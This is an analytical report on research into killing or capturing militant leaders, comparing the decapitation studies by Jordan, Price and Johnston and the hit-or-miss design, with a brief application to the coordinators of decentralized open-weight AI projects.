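# Removing Leaders: Evidence from Militant Groups and What It Implies for Decentralized AI Projects

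## What removing a leader is supposed to achieve

Leadership removal, which researchers usually call decapitation, is the killing or capture of an organization's leader or leaders by an opponent. States have long used it against insurgents and terrorist groups, and it is prominent in Israeli and US counterterrorism policy. In the best-known case, US forces killed Osama bin Laden, the founder of al-Qaeda, in Pakistan in May 2011. According to Jordan's *Leadership Decapitation*, a book-length study of the practice, al-Qaeda had a new leader the next month and went on adding affiliates in other countries. The killing was a failure if the goal was to destroy al-Qaeda, but perhaps not if the goal was justice for the attacks of September 11, 2001, or a less inspiring successor.

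Some AI work is done outside any single company, in loose communities where a handful of people set the direction and make sure everyone else's contributions fit together. Almost nobody has studied what happens to such a community when it loses those people. This report starts with militant groups because they are the organizations whose leaders opponents have removed most often, and researchers have counted what happened to the groups most carefully.

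### What counts as removal

Jordan, a political scientist, uses the term for arrests as well as killings. It does not cover most American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, which Jordan notes hit lower-level operatives rather than the upper leadership. Attacks on a group's rank and file, money or equipment reduce the people and resources it has. Removing the leader leaves nearly all of these in place, on the assumption that they are much less useful without the leader's direction.

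Colin Clarke, a security analyst, thinks removing a leader is often unlikely to work. In Tankel's roundtable *No Silver Bullets*, a set of reviews of Jordan's book, Clarke argues that terrorist groups survive the loss of even a charismatic leader more easily than severe damage to their supply lines. Clarke says that when targeted killing has worked by itself against al-Qaeda, it either stopped particular plots abroad or eliminated large parts of the network, and Clarke does not count that as decapitation.

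Researchers also disagree about how far down the hierarchy a "leader" can be. Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), a study of counterinsurgency campaigns, counts only the most powerful figure or figures in an organization. Price does the same in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), arguing that nobody can reliably identify the second tier of a secret organization from public sources. Jordan includes other high-ranking figures. Price counts 204 removals between 1970 and 2008, while Jordan counts 1,276 between 1970 and 2016, partly because of the extra years and partly because of the wider definition. In *Article Review 15* (2012), which covers the two narrower studies, Jordan warned that looking only at the very top could bias the results towards success, because that is where one person is most likely to matter.

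Price recorded another 95 changes of leadership in which no opponent killed or captured the leader. Some leaders died naturally or in accidents, while others resigned, lost their posts to rivals inside the group, or made peace and entered politics. These cases help to separate the effect of a leader's absence from the effect of an enemy's attack, although they are not removals in the strict sense.

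### What leaders do for a group

In *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership (and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting)*, Freeman (2014) explains why losing a leader could matter so much by identifying what a leader does that nobody else in the organization can do, or do as well. Freeman groups these functions into inspiration and operational direction.

Inspiration helps a leader overcome what economists call a collective action problem. Every supporter would gain if the group won, but each fighter bears the risk of death or prison alone, so each does best by letting others fight. A charismatic leader makes people willing to act for the leader and the vision despite that risk. The leader may also supply the ideology, which explains what is wrong, who is to blame, what would put it right, which means are legitimate and where the present fight belongs in history. Shoko Asahara did all of this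 for Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. He combined parts of Buddhism, Hinduism, Christianity and the prophecies of Nostradamus into its doctrine. Other leaders inherit a cause that would exist without them. Freeman remarks that Irish Catholics in 1970 did not need an ideological innovator to persuade them to resist British occupation.

Operational direction covers strategy (whether to use violence, and against whom), the choice of attacks, and the upkeep of the organization through recruitment, fundraising, training, logistics and alliances. A group that loses this kind of leader may carry out attacks less competently, raise less money and let its alliances lapse. When a group loses an inspiring leader, rival visions compete, factions split off, and members who would have risked their lives for the old leader won't do so for the new one.

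A leader can inspire a group without directing it, or direct it without inspiring it. When Peruvian police captured Abimael Guzmán, the founder of the Maoist group Shining Path, in 1992, regional commanders were already making the day-to-day decisions. The group mainly lost the man its members revered. Asahara, by contrast, ran nearly everything in Aum Shinrikyo. Freeman expects removal to harm a group most when its leader both inspires and directs it, and least when the leader does neither.

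Leaders who do neither are common, because both functions tend to move away from the founder as a group grows. Texts, videos and rituals come to carry the message, so people could act in al-Qaeda's name, for example, without having met a member. Departments or local cells take over the decisions. The leader may also never have been the one who connected people. Clarke cites research that credits al-Qaeda's middle managers with linking its leadership to its lower ranks. An opponent who removes the most famous member of such a group may therefore miss the people who do this work.

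### Price's two conditions

According to Price, removing a leader works only if the leader is important to the organization's performance and succession is difficult. Removing a gifted strategist would not work if an equally gifted deputy could take over. Nor would removing a beloved figurehead who makes no decisions, since such a leader may be irreplaceable but matter little to the organization's performance.

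Neither condition is safe to assume. Business scholars have often found less evidence than they expected that chief executives affect their firms' results, partly because markets, regulation and the firm's own structure limit what an executive can do. Price argues that terrorist groups are different because their leaders answer to no board or regulator and can change almost everything about the group.

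Price argues that three traits make terrorist leaders hard to replace. First, terrorist groups are violent, so their members form tight bonds and follow charisma more than rank, and a successor does not gain charisma with the title. Second, the groups are clandestine, so a leader has good reason not to write down how things work, since the police might find the document, and not to train a deputy, who might become a rival. Guzmán prepared nobody to take command. Third, the groups are based on values, and offering a salary will not produce a leader who can make followers believe. Drug cartels share the first two traits but exist for profit, and ambitious replacements come forward despite the danger. The cocaine industry suffered no catastrophic blow when a joint US and Colombian operation killed Pablo Escobar, head of the Medellín cartel, in 1993.

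In a review, Jordan objects that Price never defines charisma or a values-based organization, and treats every terrorist group as if it had all three traits. The theory therefore predicts that removal will succeed nearly everywhere, and cannot explain why some groups withstand the loss of a leader. Some secret organizations also do keep written records. Al-Qaeda in Iraq, for example, developed a bureaucracy despite the risk that its enemies would capture its paperwork. These objections weaken the claim that terrorist groups as a class are fragile, but they do much less damage to the two conditions, which are still worth checking for any particular organization. Freeman cautions that removal works only if the leader is important, and that even then an able successor or a wave of new sympathizers can undo the effect.

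### How researchers decide whether it worked

The main studies use different tests of success. In a 2009 article, Jordan counted a removal as successful only if the group was then inactive for two years, as University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads* explains, and measured the number and deadliness of attacks separately. Price considered the two-year test too demanding and measured how long a group lasted, from its first attack to its last, treating it as finished once two years had passed without violence. Johnston used four outcomes: whether the campaign ended, whether the government won, how many people died, and how many attacks the insurgents made. *Terrorist retaliation* (Hepworth, 2014) looked for revenge attacks in the two months after the killing of an al-Qaeda leader.

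Whether removing a leader worked can depend on which outcome is measured and over what period, as an invented case shows. A separatist group carries out 40 attacks a year and kills 60 people. In January the police arrest its leader. Two deputies compete to prove themselves, and that year the group carries out 55 attacks, most of them clumsy, and kills 45 people. It carries out 20 attacks in the second year and 5 in the third. The government then grants the region some autonomy, and the violence stops for good. Similar groups that keep their leaders usually last another ten years.

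| Measure | Did the arrest succeed? |
|---|---|
| Collapse (two years of inactivity after the arrest) | No; the attacks continued in both years |
| Lifespan, against similar groups | Yes; about three more years instead of ten |
| Number of attacks in the first year | No; up from 40 to 55 |
| Deaths in the first year | Yes; down from 60 to 45 |
| End of the war in the year of the arrest | No |
| End of the war within five years | Yes |
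| Government victory | Not clearly; the group won part of what it wanted |

Real data can diverge in the same way. Peace Science Digest's *Is Leadership Decapitation Effective at Sustainably Ending Civil War?* summarizes a 2020 study by the political scientist Kirssa Cline Ryckman, who found that removing rebel leaders made civil wars more likely to end but did not change the likelihood of a government victory.

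Each measure has its own weakness. Attack counts depend on knowing who attacked, and the Global Terrorism Database, a standard source, attributes 36 percent of its incidents to unknown groups. In Tankel's roundtable, Craig Whiteside, who studies the Islamic State, notes that Jordan's book, which relies on that database, lists five attacks by al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2006. Whiteside has collected 1,104 media statements that the movement issued that year, and more than nine in ten of the statements he collected for 2006 and 2007 claimed at least one attack.

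Price prefers to measure a group's lifespan because this avoids much of this counting, but it can be hard to tell whether losing a leader caused the group to end. Jordan objects that if a group dissolves ten years after the loss, something else may well have been the cause. Researchers must also decide what counts as an end. When a small Salvadoran group joined a larger alliance in 1980, Price recorded it as surviving until the alliance made peace in 1991, but someone else might have recorded it as ending at the merger. Price concluded that removing leaders shortens the lives of terrorist groups, while Jordan concluded that on the whole it does not. The choice of measure explains only part of that disagreement.

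### Loosely organized AI projects

An AI model consists largely of parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that its developers adjust during training until the model performs well. If the developers publish those numbers, the model is called open-weight. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download it, run it and usually train it further, and the developers cannot recall the copies.

Much of the software around such models is open source, meaning its code is public and its license lets others reuse it. Each project has one or more maintainers, people with the authority to accept changes and publish releases. If the maintainers disappear, or take the project in a direction its users dislike, anyone may start a fork, an independent continuation from a copy of the code or model. Creating a fork takes almost no effort, but maintaining it requires people who understand the code and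 are willing to keep working on it.

In decentralized training, participants train a model on computers in many places, often with different owners, connected over the internet, rather than in one data center. Each machine does part of the work, and software combines the results into a single model. Someone has to write that software, choose the data, persuade people to lend their machines and fix failures. Once the model is finished, it can run on a laptop or a rented server without any of this work, whatever has happened to the people who made it.

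How much these efforts depend on particular people varies with how they are organized. A company that publishes open weights still has a payroll, property and a board that can appoint a new chief executive. A volunteer community has coordinators who set direction, assign work or hold the contributors together, though they may not employ anyone. Its members take part out of interest, conviction or hope of a reputation, or because an employer gives them the time. Independent users have only the model they downloaded in common, and nobody directs them. One model can involve all three groups, with a company that trained it, volunteers who write the tools for running it, and thousands of independent users who adapt it for their own purposes.

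Price's first condition could easily hold for a volunteer community, where two or three people may do most of the coordinating. The second is more doubtful, because public code and years of public discussion give a successor the written record that a clandestine leader avoids keeping. But volunteers who joined because they believed in the project, or in the person running it, may not be loyal to the next leader. Estimates of how quickly militant groups end cannot be applied directly to ordinary open AI projects, which are neither violent nor secret. Their coordinators are civilians doing lawful work, and are far more likely to resign or take another job than to face an opponent.

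The measurement problem does carry over to AI projects. Suppose that a project's coordinators leave, its website closes and its next training run never starts, while a fork keeps publishing improvements and every downloaded copy still works. The project has survived by Price's rule for the Salvadoran group, but it has stopped if the measure is new models trained. Scattered users have no one whose departure would interrupt them. Whether a company or volunteer community held together by a few people would stop without them is an open and practical question.

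## Comparing groups that lost leaders with groups that did not

The most direct way to test whether removing leaders works is to compare how long many militant groups lasted, some that lost their leaders and some that kept them. The early studies were too small to settle much. Lisa Langdon and colleagues (2004) studied nineteen organizations from 1750 onwards, including the Shining Path and the Mormon Church, and concluded that a group could generally change leaders without endangering itself. Aaron Mannes (2008) compared the frequency of attacks before and after sixty removals, but chance could have produced most of the differences.

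Jordan and Price, who reached opposite conclusions, worked with far more cases.

### Collapse rates and the baseline

For the 2009 study, Jordan gathered 298 incidents between 1945 and 2004 in which groups lost leaders, according to University of Chicago Magazine. Terrorist groups often end for reasons unrelated to their leaders, so Jordan also looked at groups that had kept theirs. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that 70 percent of those groups collapsed, and that groups that had lost a leader collapsed less often. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al-Qaida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?* breaks the gap down by type of group. Religious groups that lost leaders declined at a rate 15 percent below that of other religious groups, and the gap was about 7 percent for groups built on a political ideology.

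A group has to last for a while before anyone can remove its leader. This could explain why these figures appear to show that removing a leader helps keep a group alive.

Suppose that removing a leader has no effect on how long a group lasts. Every group has the same constant risk of ending, which gives it an average life of ten years, and a separate, equal risk of losing its leader. Half of the groups will end before losing a leader, after five years on average. The other half will lose a leader first, also after five years on average, and will then last another ten on average, since the loss makes no difference. An analyst who compares the two sets afterwards will find that the groups that lost leaders lasted fifteen years on average and the others five, so removal would appear to have tripled a group's life.

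Jordan's 2009 figures measure collapse rather than lifespan, so the distortion may be much smaller, but it is in the same direction. A group that fell apart in its second year probably never had time to lose a leader, and it counts as a collapse in the baseline. The 70 percent figure is also hard to compare with the results of a two-year test. A group that never lost a leader has no date from which to count the two years, so the figure presumably covers collapse at any time in the period.

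Jordan's later dataset is much larger, with 1,276 removals. In a summary for The Cipher Brief, Jordan puts the number of groups at 290. Tankel's roundtable gives 180, which is probably the number that lost at least one leader. Jordan examined how long groups lasted as well as whether they collapsed. Losing a leader made no statistically significant difference to survival. Attacks did not become less frequent, and they increased among the most active groups. Groups that lost leaders did about as well as the rest, rather than better as in the 2009 result, although Jordan still holds that removal emboldens some of them.

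Megan Stewart, who studies civil wars, points out in Tankel's roundtable that most of these incidents involve only nine organizations. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates account for 288, and Jordan counts 81 against Hamas. This is a problem for any success rate calculated per removal. A group that collapses the first time it loses a leader adds one success and drops out of the data, while a group that survives can keep adding failures for decades. If nine groups collapse at the first removal and a tenth survives 91 of them, removal has ended nine of the ten groups, but the success rate per removal is only 9 percent. Jordan also compared the lifespans of whole groups, which largely avoids this problem.

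### Following groups from year to year

Price's 204 removals come from a dataset of 207 groups in 65 countries. One existing database lists 856 groups, including the Autonomous Decorators, a German group whose only recorded attack was throwing bags of paint at the interior ministry. To exclude such groups, Price required either at least four attacks, at least one of them fatal, or a place on a major power's list of terrorist organizations.

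The entry rule probably makes very early removals look less effective than they are. If the police arrest a leader after a group's second attack and the group falls apart, the group never enters the data, even though its collapse is about as clear a success as leadership removal could have. Price checked a stricter threshold of five attacks and found consistent results.

Of the 207 groups, 131 lost a leader to an opponent at least once. By 2008, 93 of those (71 percent) had ended, compared with 44 of the other 76 (58 percent). These raw counts show the reverse of the pattern Jordan found in 2009. However, the gap of 13 percentage points is modest, and the counts ignore when each group lost its leader and how old the group was at the time.

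To take account of timing, Price used a Cox model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. A summary from the Belfer Center spells out the analogy, with terrorist groups as the patients and removal as the treatment. The model describes the hazard, which is the rate at which groups end at a given age, among those that have lasted that long:

h(t) = h0(t) exp(b'x)

Here t is the group's age. The baseline hazard, h0(t), is the same for all groups and can rise or fall with age in any way. The list x contains the group's characteristics, such as whether it has an ally and whether it has lost its leader, and the list b contains a weight for each characteristic, which the researcher estimates from the data. The term b'x is the sum of the characteristics, each multiplied by its weight.

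Suppose two groups of the same age differ only in that one has lost its leader. Dividing that group's hazard by the other's cancels the baseline and everything else the groups have in common. The result is the hazard ratio, exp(b), where b is the weight for losing a leader. A weight of 0 gives a ratio of 1, meaning no difference, and a weight of 1.28 gives a ratio of 3.6.

The model accounts for the head start that long-lived groups had in the simple comparison. A group that loses its leader in its eighth year counts among the groups that have not lost a leader for its first seven years, and among those that have only after that. At every age, the model compares it with other groups that have lasted that long. Groups still active in 2008 stay in the analysis as groups that survived at least until then.

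The comparison requires an assumption about how long a removal affects a group. Price tried three: the rest of the group's life, two years, and only the year of the removal. In every version, groups that had lost leaders were more likely to end, with hazard ratios between 3.6 and 6.7. The estimates control for the group's allies and rivals, its size and ideology, the kind of government it faced, and that country's income per person, a rough proxy for how well the state could fight terrorism.

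Hazard ratios can sound more dramatic than they are. If a typical group had a 5 percent chance of ending in any given year, a hazard ratio of 3.6 would raise that chance to about 17 percent, and a ratio of 6.7 would raise it to about 29 percent. Over ten years, a ratio of 3.6 would roughly double the share of groups that end, from about 40 percent to 84 percent, provided the effect lasted that long.

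### An effect that shrinks

An ordinary Cox model assumes that the hazard ratio is the same at every age. When Price tested the assumption, leadership removal was the one variable that violated it, badly enough to make the whole model fail the test. Price's remedy was to let the effect change with time. In the revised model the hazard ratio for a group that has lost its leader is

exp(2.17 - 0.073t)

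and it works out as follows:

| t (years) | 2.17 - 0.073t | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.17 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 1.44 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 2.0 |

The ratio falls by about 7 percent each year, halving roughly every nine and a half years. Price writes that removal may have no effect by about the twentieth year, but under the formula the ratio is still 2.0 at twenty years and does not reach 1 until just before thirty. Price may have had the margin of error in mind, since few groups get that old and an estimate of 2.0 based on few cases could easily be compatible with no effect.

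In Price's model, t is almost certainly the group's age, though the article is inconsistent about this. Price says at one point that the effect shrinks every year after a removal, and a footnote also mentions years after decapitation. But Price's worked example concerns a group in its first year, and Price concludes that the longer a state takes to remove a leader, the less the removal achieves. Price also says in the abstract that the effect falls with the age of the group. The strongest evidence is that the next model adds a separate counter of the years since the last removal, which would be redundant if t already measured that. On that reading, Price estimates that removing the leader of a brand-new group makes it more than eight times as likely to end as a similar group that keeps its leader. A ten-year-old group that loses its leader is about four times as likely to end.

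Price's formula does not clearly show that older groups are tougher. If it applies the effect of a removal for the rest of the group's life, as Price's wording suggests, every ten-year-old group that has ever lost its leader gets the same ratio of 4.2, whether the loss came last month or eight years ago. Older groups are more likely to have lost a leader long ago, so the ratio could fall with age partly because groups recover over time, and not only because older groups are tougher. Price's advice to target leaders as early as possible depends on age itself explaining much of the fall. Jordan rejects much else in the study but agrees that age matters, having also found that removal achieves little once a group is more than about twenty years old.

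### The argument over two years

Price objects that Jordan's 2009 test required removing a leader to be a silver bullet, which nobody expects it to be. Two years may be a sensible period for judging a policy, but the cut-off is arbitrary if the damage to a group lasts longer. Price compares this to judging chemotherapy by how the patient feels during treatment.

Of the 131 groups in Price's data that lost a leader, 40 ended within two years, 53 ended later, and 38 were still active in 2008. By Jordan's strict standard, removal failed against 91 of the 131.

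In the published reply, Jordan cites the same figure and asks how long the rest of the groups took to end. Late endings may have other causes, which is a fair objection to the version of Price's model in which the effect of removing a leader never wears off. In that version, if a group lost its leader in 1980 and made peace in 1995, the peace would count towards the effect of the removal, despite the fifteen years of politics in between.

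This objection is much weaker against the version in which Price limited the effect of losing a leader to two years so that the results could be compared with Jordan's. That version would not count the 1995 peace in favor of removal, yet it still found that groups that had recently lost leaders were at least 3.6 times more likely to end.

A rough calculation shows how both researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same 30 percent. Price estimates that the average group lasted 16.2 years. If groups ended at a steady rate, about 12 percent of them would end in any two-year period, whatever happened to their leaders. Thirty percent is much higher than that, so groups that lose a leader may be ending much faster than they otherwise would have. But most of them still exist two years later, which falls short of the hope that killing a leader will finish the group.

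Jordan's wider definition of a leader may be the main reason the studies disagree, since the two-year rule is not. Price's data include about one and a half removals for each group that lost any leaders, while Jordan's later data include about seven. Jordan's own results suggest that the definition matters, because removing the top leader was more likely to stop a group's activity than removing someone else in the upper ranks. Combining both kinds of removal therefore lowers the average effect.

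Jordan and Price also study different groups and periods. Jordan includes insurgent armies that hold territory if they also attack civilians. Jordan's later data continue for eight years after Price's end, through much of the American campaign against al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. A useful test would be to run Price's model on Jordan's later data, counting only top leaders. If the effect reappeared, most of the dispute would be about definitions.

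### Which groups lose their leaders

Comparing groups that lost leaders with groups that did not can still produce selection bias. Researchers in a drug trial assign the treatment at random so that the two sets of patients start out alike, but states don't choose at random whose leader to kill or arrest. If the groups that lost leaders were already different from the others, that difference will look like an effect of the removal.

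In Price's data, the groups that lost leaders differed in size and ideology from those that did not. Of the 48 groups with fewer than 100 members, 37 lost a leader, but only 6 of the 20 groups with more than 10,000 members did. Left-wing groups lost leaders much more often than nationalist ones (55 of 74, against 36 of 74). A Cox model can adjust for size and ideology, which Price recorded, but not for unrecorded factors such as morale or how many members were already talking to the police.

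These hidden differences could make removing leaders look more effective than it is. A group that is falling apart produces informers, loses its safe houses and becomes easier to infiltrate, so the police catch its leader shortly before it would have ended anyway. The Shining Path may be an example. People often attribute its collapse to the capture of Abimael Guzmán in 1992, but Jordan argues that the group withstood that loss and that its activity fell sharply only after the arrest of a later leader, Óscar Ramírez Durand, in 1999. By then the group had already lost many of its members, and its internal organization was weak. Comparing only the dates of the second arrest and the decline would therefore give the arrest too much credit. Rich states pose a similar problem because they may be better both at catching leaders and at defeating groups by other means. Price adjusted for this using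 income per person, which is a crude measure of police quality.

Selection can also make removal look less effective than it is. Governments put the most effort into the groups they fear most, which tend to be hard to destroy by any method. In Tankel's roundtable, Stewart adds that groups may become resilient because states keep targeting them. A group that expects to lose its leaders has good reason to guard them better and settle the succession in advance, and other groups can copy these measures. If so, the poor results against al-Qaeda and Hamas partly reflect those groups' decades of experience of losing leaders, and are weaker evidence of what would happen to a group without that experience.

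The direction of the bias may differ between the two datasets. Jordan's later dataset contains many repeated strikes against a few durable organizations, which should lower the apparent effect of removing a leader. Price's has a larger share of groups that lost a leader once or twice, some of them tiny. Arrests of leaders whose groups were already failing could raise the apparent effect there. This would help explain the disagreement, but neither dataset can confirm it.

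Price looked for a natural experiment to address this problem. Badly run groups might be more likely to lose leaders to police work, but not to illness or car crashes. If groups also tended to end after losing a leader to illness or a crash, the loss itself must be part of the cause. Price found that such groups were 2.5 times more likely to end than others, with a p-value of 0.07. This means that if these deaths made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur about 7 percent of the time. Price took the result as a sign that selection was not driving the main finding, and thought it more impressive because some of the leaders had long illnesses, which gave their groups time to prepare.

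The comparison with natural deaths is somewhat useful, but it rests on very few cases, which the article counts as 16 in one place and 11 in another. None of the groups whose leaders died naturally ended in the year of the death, whereas killing or capturing a leader multiplied the hazard of a group ending by 7.2 in the year it happened. One possible explanation is that raids also lead to seized documents and further arrests. Another is that many of the groups were already close to ending when the police arrived.

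Resignations and expulsions raise the same doubt. In the same year-by-year comparison, groups were 4.7 times more likely to end if their leader resigned and 5.8 times more likely if they expelled him. Price found no statistically significant difference between these figures and the 7.2 for killing or capture, and concluded that any change of leader can hasten a group's end. But it is at least as plausible that leaders resign or are expelled because their groups are already failing.

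The most useful comparison would be between groups whose leaders were removed and groups whose leaders survived an attempt to remove them. Jordan left failed attempts out of the later dataset, and Price recorded only cases in which a group lost its leader.

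## Comparing attempts that succeeded with attempts that failed

Jones and Olken (2007) had already made this kind of comparison for national leaders in *Hit or Miss?*, to test whether killing a leader changes what happens to the country. Assassins often strike during wars and other crises, when a country may be about to change anyway. But luck often decides whether the leader dies. In 1939 Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there, because bad weather had ruled out flying back to Berlin and he had to catch a train.

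Later researchers borrowed the approach, known as the hit-or-miss design, for militant groups. It has four steps:

1. Collect attempts on leaders, including the failures, that went far enough for luck to matter.
2. Treat the failures as the comparison group. They show what tends to happen when a situation is bad enough for someone to attack the leader, but the leader survives.
3. Check whether the successes and failures looked alike beforehand. If most of the successes happened in rich countries, for example, something other than luck was probably at work.
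4. Compare what happened afterwards.

In the third step, the researcher can detect only differences that someone has measured, so the results depend heavily on which attempts the researcher includes in the first step.

### Attempts on national leaders

Jones and Olken searched the archives of three American newspapers and found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of them fatal. They left out coups, in which the killer wants to take the leader's place, and plots that never got as far as an attack. For the main analysis they kept only the 251 attempts in which the attacker used the weapon.

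The study adjusted for the type of weapon because some types succeeded more often than others. It then compared successful and failed attempts on eight traits measured in the year before each attempt, including whether the country was a democracy, whether it was at war, and how long the leader had been in office. Only population differed significantly, which is not alarming because eight independent checks would produce at least one significant difference by chance about a third of the time.

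A country whose autocrat was killed was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy by the following year than one whose autocrat survived an attempt. The difference was still visible ten years later. Later changes of leader were also more likely to be lawful. Killing a democratic leader made no difference on either measure, which makes sense if courts, legislatures and elections limit what such a leader can do.

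The results for war were more mixed. New wars were equally likely to begin whether the attempt succeeded or failed. If the leader died, smaller conflicts already under way were 33 percentage points more likely to intensify, and there was weak evidence that large wars ended sooner.

### Attempts on insurgent leaders

Johnston applied the design to 90 counterinsurgency campaigns between 1975 and 2003. Each was a war of at least a month between a state and a less well-equipped group that used guerrilla tactics and operated among civilians. Johnston searched English-language news for attempts to kill or capture the groups' top leaders, and required a second source for each one. He excluded rumored plots and operations that began after the leader had escaped.

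That left 118 attempts, of which 46 (39 percent) removed a leader. The stated dates are slightly off, since five of the 46 removals on Johnston's list took place between 2004 and 2009.

Governments sometimes tried more than once in the same year, so the main analysis uses campaign-years, meaning one year of one war. There are 103 with at least one attempt. In 45 of them the government removed a leader, and in the other 58 it tried and failed. Johnston compared them with this regression equation:

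Y = b0 + b1 SUCCESS + cX + e

Y is the outcome, for example 1 if the war ended that year and 0 if it continued. SUCCESS is 1 if the government removed a leader and 0 if its attempt failed. X contains the variables the researcher holds constant, c contains their weights, and e is everything the equation leaves out. b0 is the baseline level of the outcome. The researcher wants to estimate b1, the average difference in the outcome between years of success and years of failure when X is the same.

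Every version of the comparison controls for the decade and the number of attempts that year. The number of attempts matters because a government that tries five times has more chances to succeed, and may also be fighting harder in other ways.

b1 measures the effect of removing a leader only if SUCCESS is unrelated to e. If armies that are already winning are also better at catching leaders, b1 will include some of the effect of their momentum.

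Johnston tested the assumption by comparing successful and failed cases in the year before each attempt. Most of the figures are logarithms, which keep a few very large countries from dominating the averages.

| Trait | Before successes | Before failures | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Income per person | 7.69 | 7.70 | 0.95 |
| Population (thousands) | 11.13 | 10.36 | 0.07 |
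| Military personnel | 5.24 | 4.95 | 0.45 |
| Elevation of the war zone (meters) | 5.87 | 6.09 | 0.41 |
| Distance from the capital (kilometers) | 5.15 | 5.35 | 0.71 |

Population is again the exception. The typical country had about 68 million people where attempts succeeded and 32 million where they failed, after converting the figures back from logarithms. India may explain much of this difference, since 11 of the 46 removals happened there. Johnston's main estimates barely change after adjusting for world region, so the population difference probably does not explain them.

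The high p-values in the other rows are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear, because a test with about a hundred cases can miss sizable differences. Average income is almost identical in the two sets, but given the margin of error, the countries with successful attempts could be anywhere from a third poorer to nearly half richer. A more serious problem is that none of the six traits describes how the war was going.

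### What happened after a success

Campaigns were 27 percentage points likelier to end in a year when the government removed a leader than in a year when it tried and failed. The estimate is 0.273 and its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is 0.079. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

0.273 ± 1.96 × 0.079 = 0.273 ± 0.155

The data are compatible with an effect of between 12 and 43 percentage points. The government was also 32 percentage points more likely to win, with an interval from 18 to 46.

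These are large effects. In Johnston's data, about 9 percent of campaigns end in any given year, and the government wins in about 5 percent. If those rates also apply to years with failed attempts, removing a leader raises the chance of each outcome to a little over a third. Even the low end of each interval would more than double the usual rate. But nearly two-thirds of the campaigns would still be under way at the end of the year.

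Taken at face value, the estimates also mean that the extra war endings were all government victories. Ryckman (2020), in *Lasting peace or temporary calm?*, found instead that wars tended to end through inactivity after a removal. According to Peace Science Digest, Ryckman studied 54 removals between 1989 and 2014, and in 30 of them the war ended that year or the next.

Some of this disagreement may come from different definitions of victory. Johnston counts a victory when a war ends on terms favorable to the government, which could include a rebellion that dies out. Ryckman puts such cases in a separate category. The distinction matters for whether the war resumes. None of the wars that ended with both a removal and a government victory resumed within three years, but removing the leader did little to keep a war that had died down from starting again.

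Johnston's evidence on violence is less stable. The models estimate proportional changes, which work out as follows:

| Model | Deaths | Insurgent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 54% lower (not significant) | 24% higher (not significant) |
| Adding type of attempt and region | 86% lower | 52% lower |
| Also adding the previous year's level | 81% lower | 81% lower |

If luck had decided which attempts succeeded, adjusting for other factors should not change the estimates much. The estimates for endings and victories stay about the same, but the estimate for attacks changes from a small increase to a large fall. That change could still be chance, because the unadjusted estimate is so imprecise that it is consistent with anything from half as many attacks to three times as many. The deaths counted include soldiers, civilians and insurgents, so fewer deaths could partly mean that the army was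 killing fewer people.

Other studies using the same design have produced mixed results. Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, found that attacks in Pakistan increased after drone strikes that hit a leader, compared with strikes that missed. *Leadership Transitions and Rebel Group Violence*, a 2022 preprint covering 15 of the largest rebel groups in Syria's civil war, reports that a group became less violent after losing a senior leader, but not after losing a mid-level one. It also reports that overall violence in the war did not fall, possibly because fighters defected to other groups. A government that counted only attacks by the group it had hit would then overestimate what it had achieved.

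Johnston's results also seem to contradict the finding that removing a leader achieves less as a group ages. Removal raised the chance of government victory by 28 points in campaigns of up to ten years, and by 46 points in longer ones. In a review, Jordan objects that ten years is too early a dividing line, because the effect fades at around twenty years in both Jordan's data and Price's. The evidence for a contradiction is weak anyway, since only 27 of the campaign-years come from the longer campaigns. The 18-point difference has a standard error of about 18 points, so it could easily be zero. Campaign length is also an imperfect measure of a group's age, because a campaign can be much younger than the group fighting it.

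### Whether luck decided

Failed attempts are easier to hide than successful ones, so some may be missing from the data. Johnston argues that insurgents have a strong incentive to publicize an attempt their leader survived, because it makes the government look incompetent. Any missing failures would bias the result only if they differed from the recorded ones.

Suppose there were really 100 years with failed attempts, and the war ended in 10 of them. If reporters covered all 10 of those years but only 50 of the other 90, the war would appear to have ended in 17 percent of years with failed attempts instead of 10 percent. Because failed attempts are the comparison group, the estimated effect of removing a leader would be too small. Johnston thinks any bias probably runs in this direction, since the press is most attentive at critical moments.

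The opposite error, under-reporting failed attempts, would have to be very large to explain the whole result. At the usual rate of 9 percent, the war would have ended in about 5 of the 58 years with a failed attempt. For that rate to match the rate after a success, Johnston would need to have missed about 25 more such years, with the war ending in every one. There were only 90 campaigns in total, so under-reporting is not a plausible explanation by itself.

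A better explanation for at least part of the effect is that armies catch leaders because they are already winning. Johnston's list of successes includes Velupillai Prabhakaran, the leader of the Tamil Tigers, whom Sri Lankan forces killed in May 2009 as they overran the last of the group's territory. This counts in the comparison as a removal and a government victory in the same year, but the army could reach Prabhakaran because it had nearly won.

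The balance test would not detect this, because a country's income and elevation do not change when its army starts winning. Yearly data make the problem worse because they do not show the order of events within the year.

Jones and Olken's comparison is more reliable than Johnston's because, once an attacker has fired at a president, whether the president survives is largely luck. When they kept only the failures in which the leader was wounded, which left 40, most of the estimates stayed similar, although some were no longer statistically significant. More than half of Johnston's attempts were raids, sweeps or combat operations, whose success depends much more on who controls the area and who is willing to talk to the army.

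Studies of other kinds of attack show that success can follow a pattern. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) reports that successful coups tended to happen in countries with slower growth and less durable regimes than failed coups did. *Terrorism & Democracy in Burkina-Faso* (2025) finds that the success of terrorist attacks was unrelated to most local conditions, including education, health and access to natural resources, but depended on the level of institutional services and the distance from two areas in neighboring Mali and Niger. Researchers who know about such a pattern can adjust for it. For Johnston's campaigns, the most useful addition would be a measure of which side was gaining ground in the months before each attempt.

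### Whether failure makes things worse

The gap in outcomes between successful and failed attempts could arise because removing a leader helps the government, or because a botched attempt angers people and prolongs the war. If the gap came entirely from the harm caused by failed attempts, b1 would be just as large, but the government would do better not to attempt removals at all.

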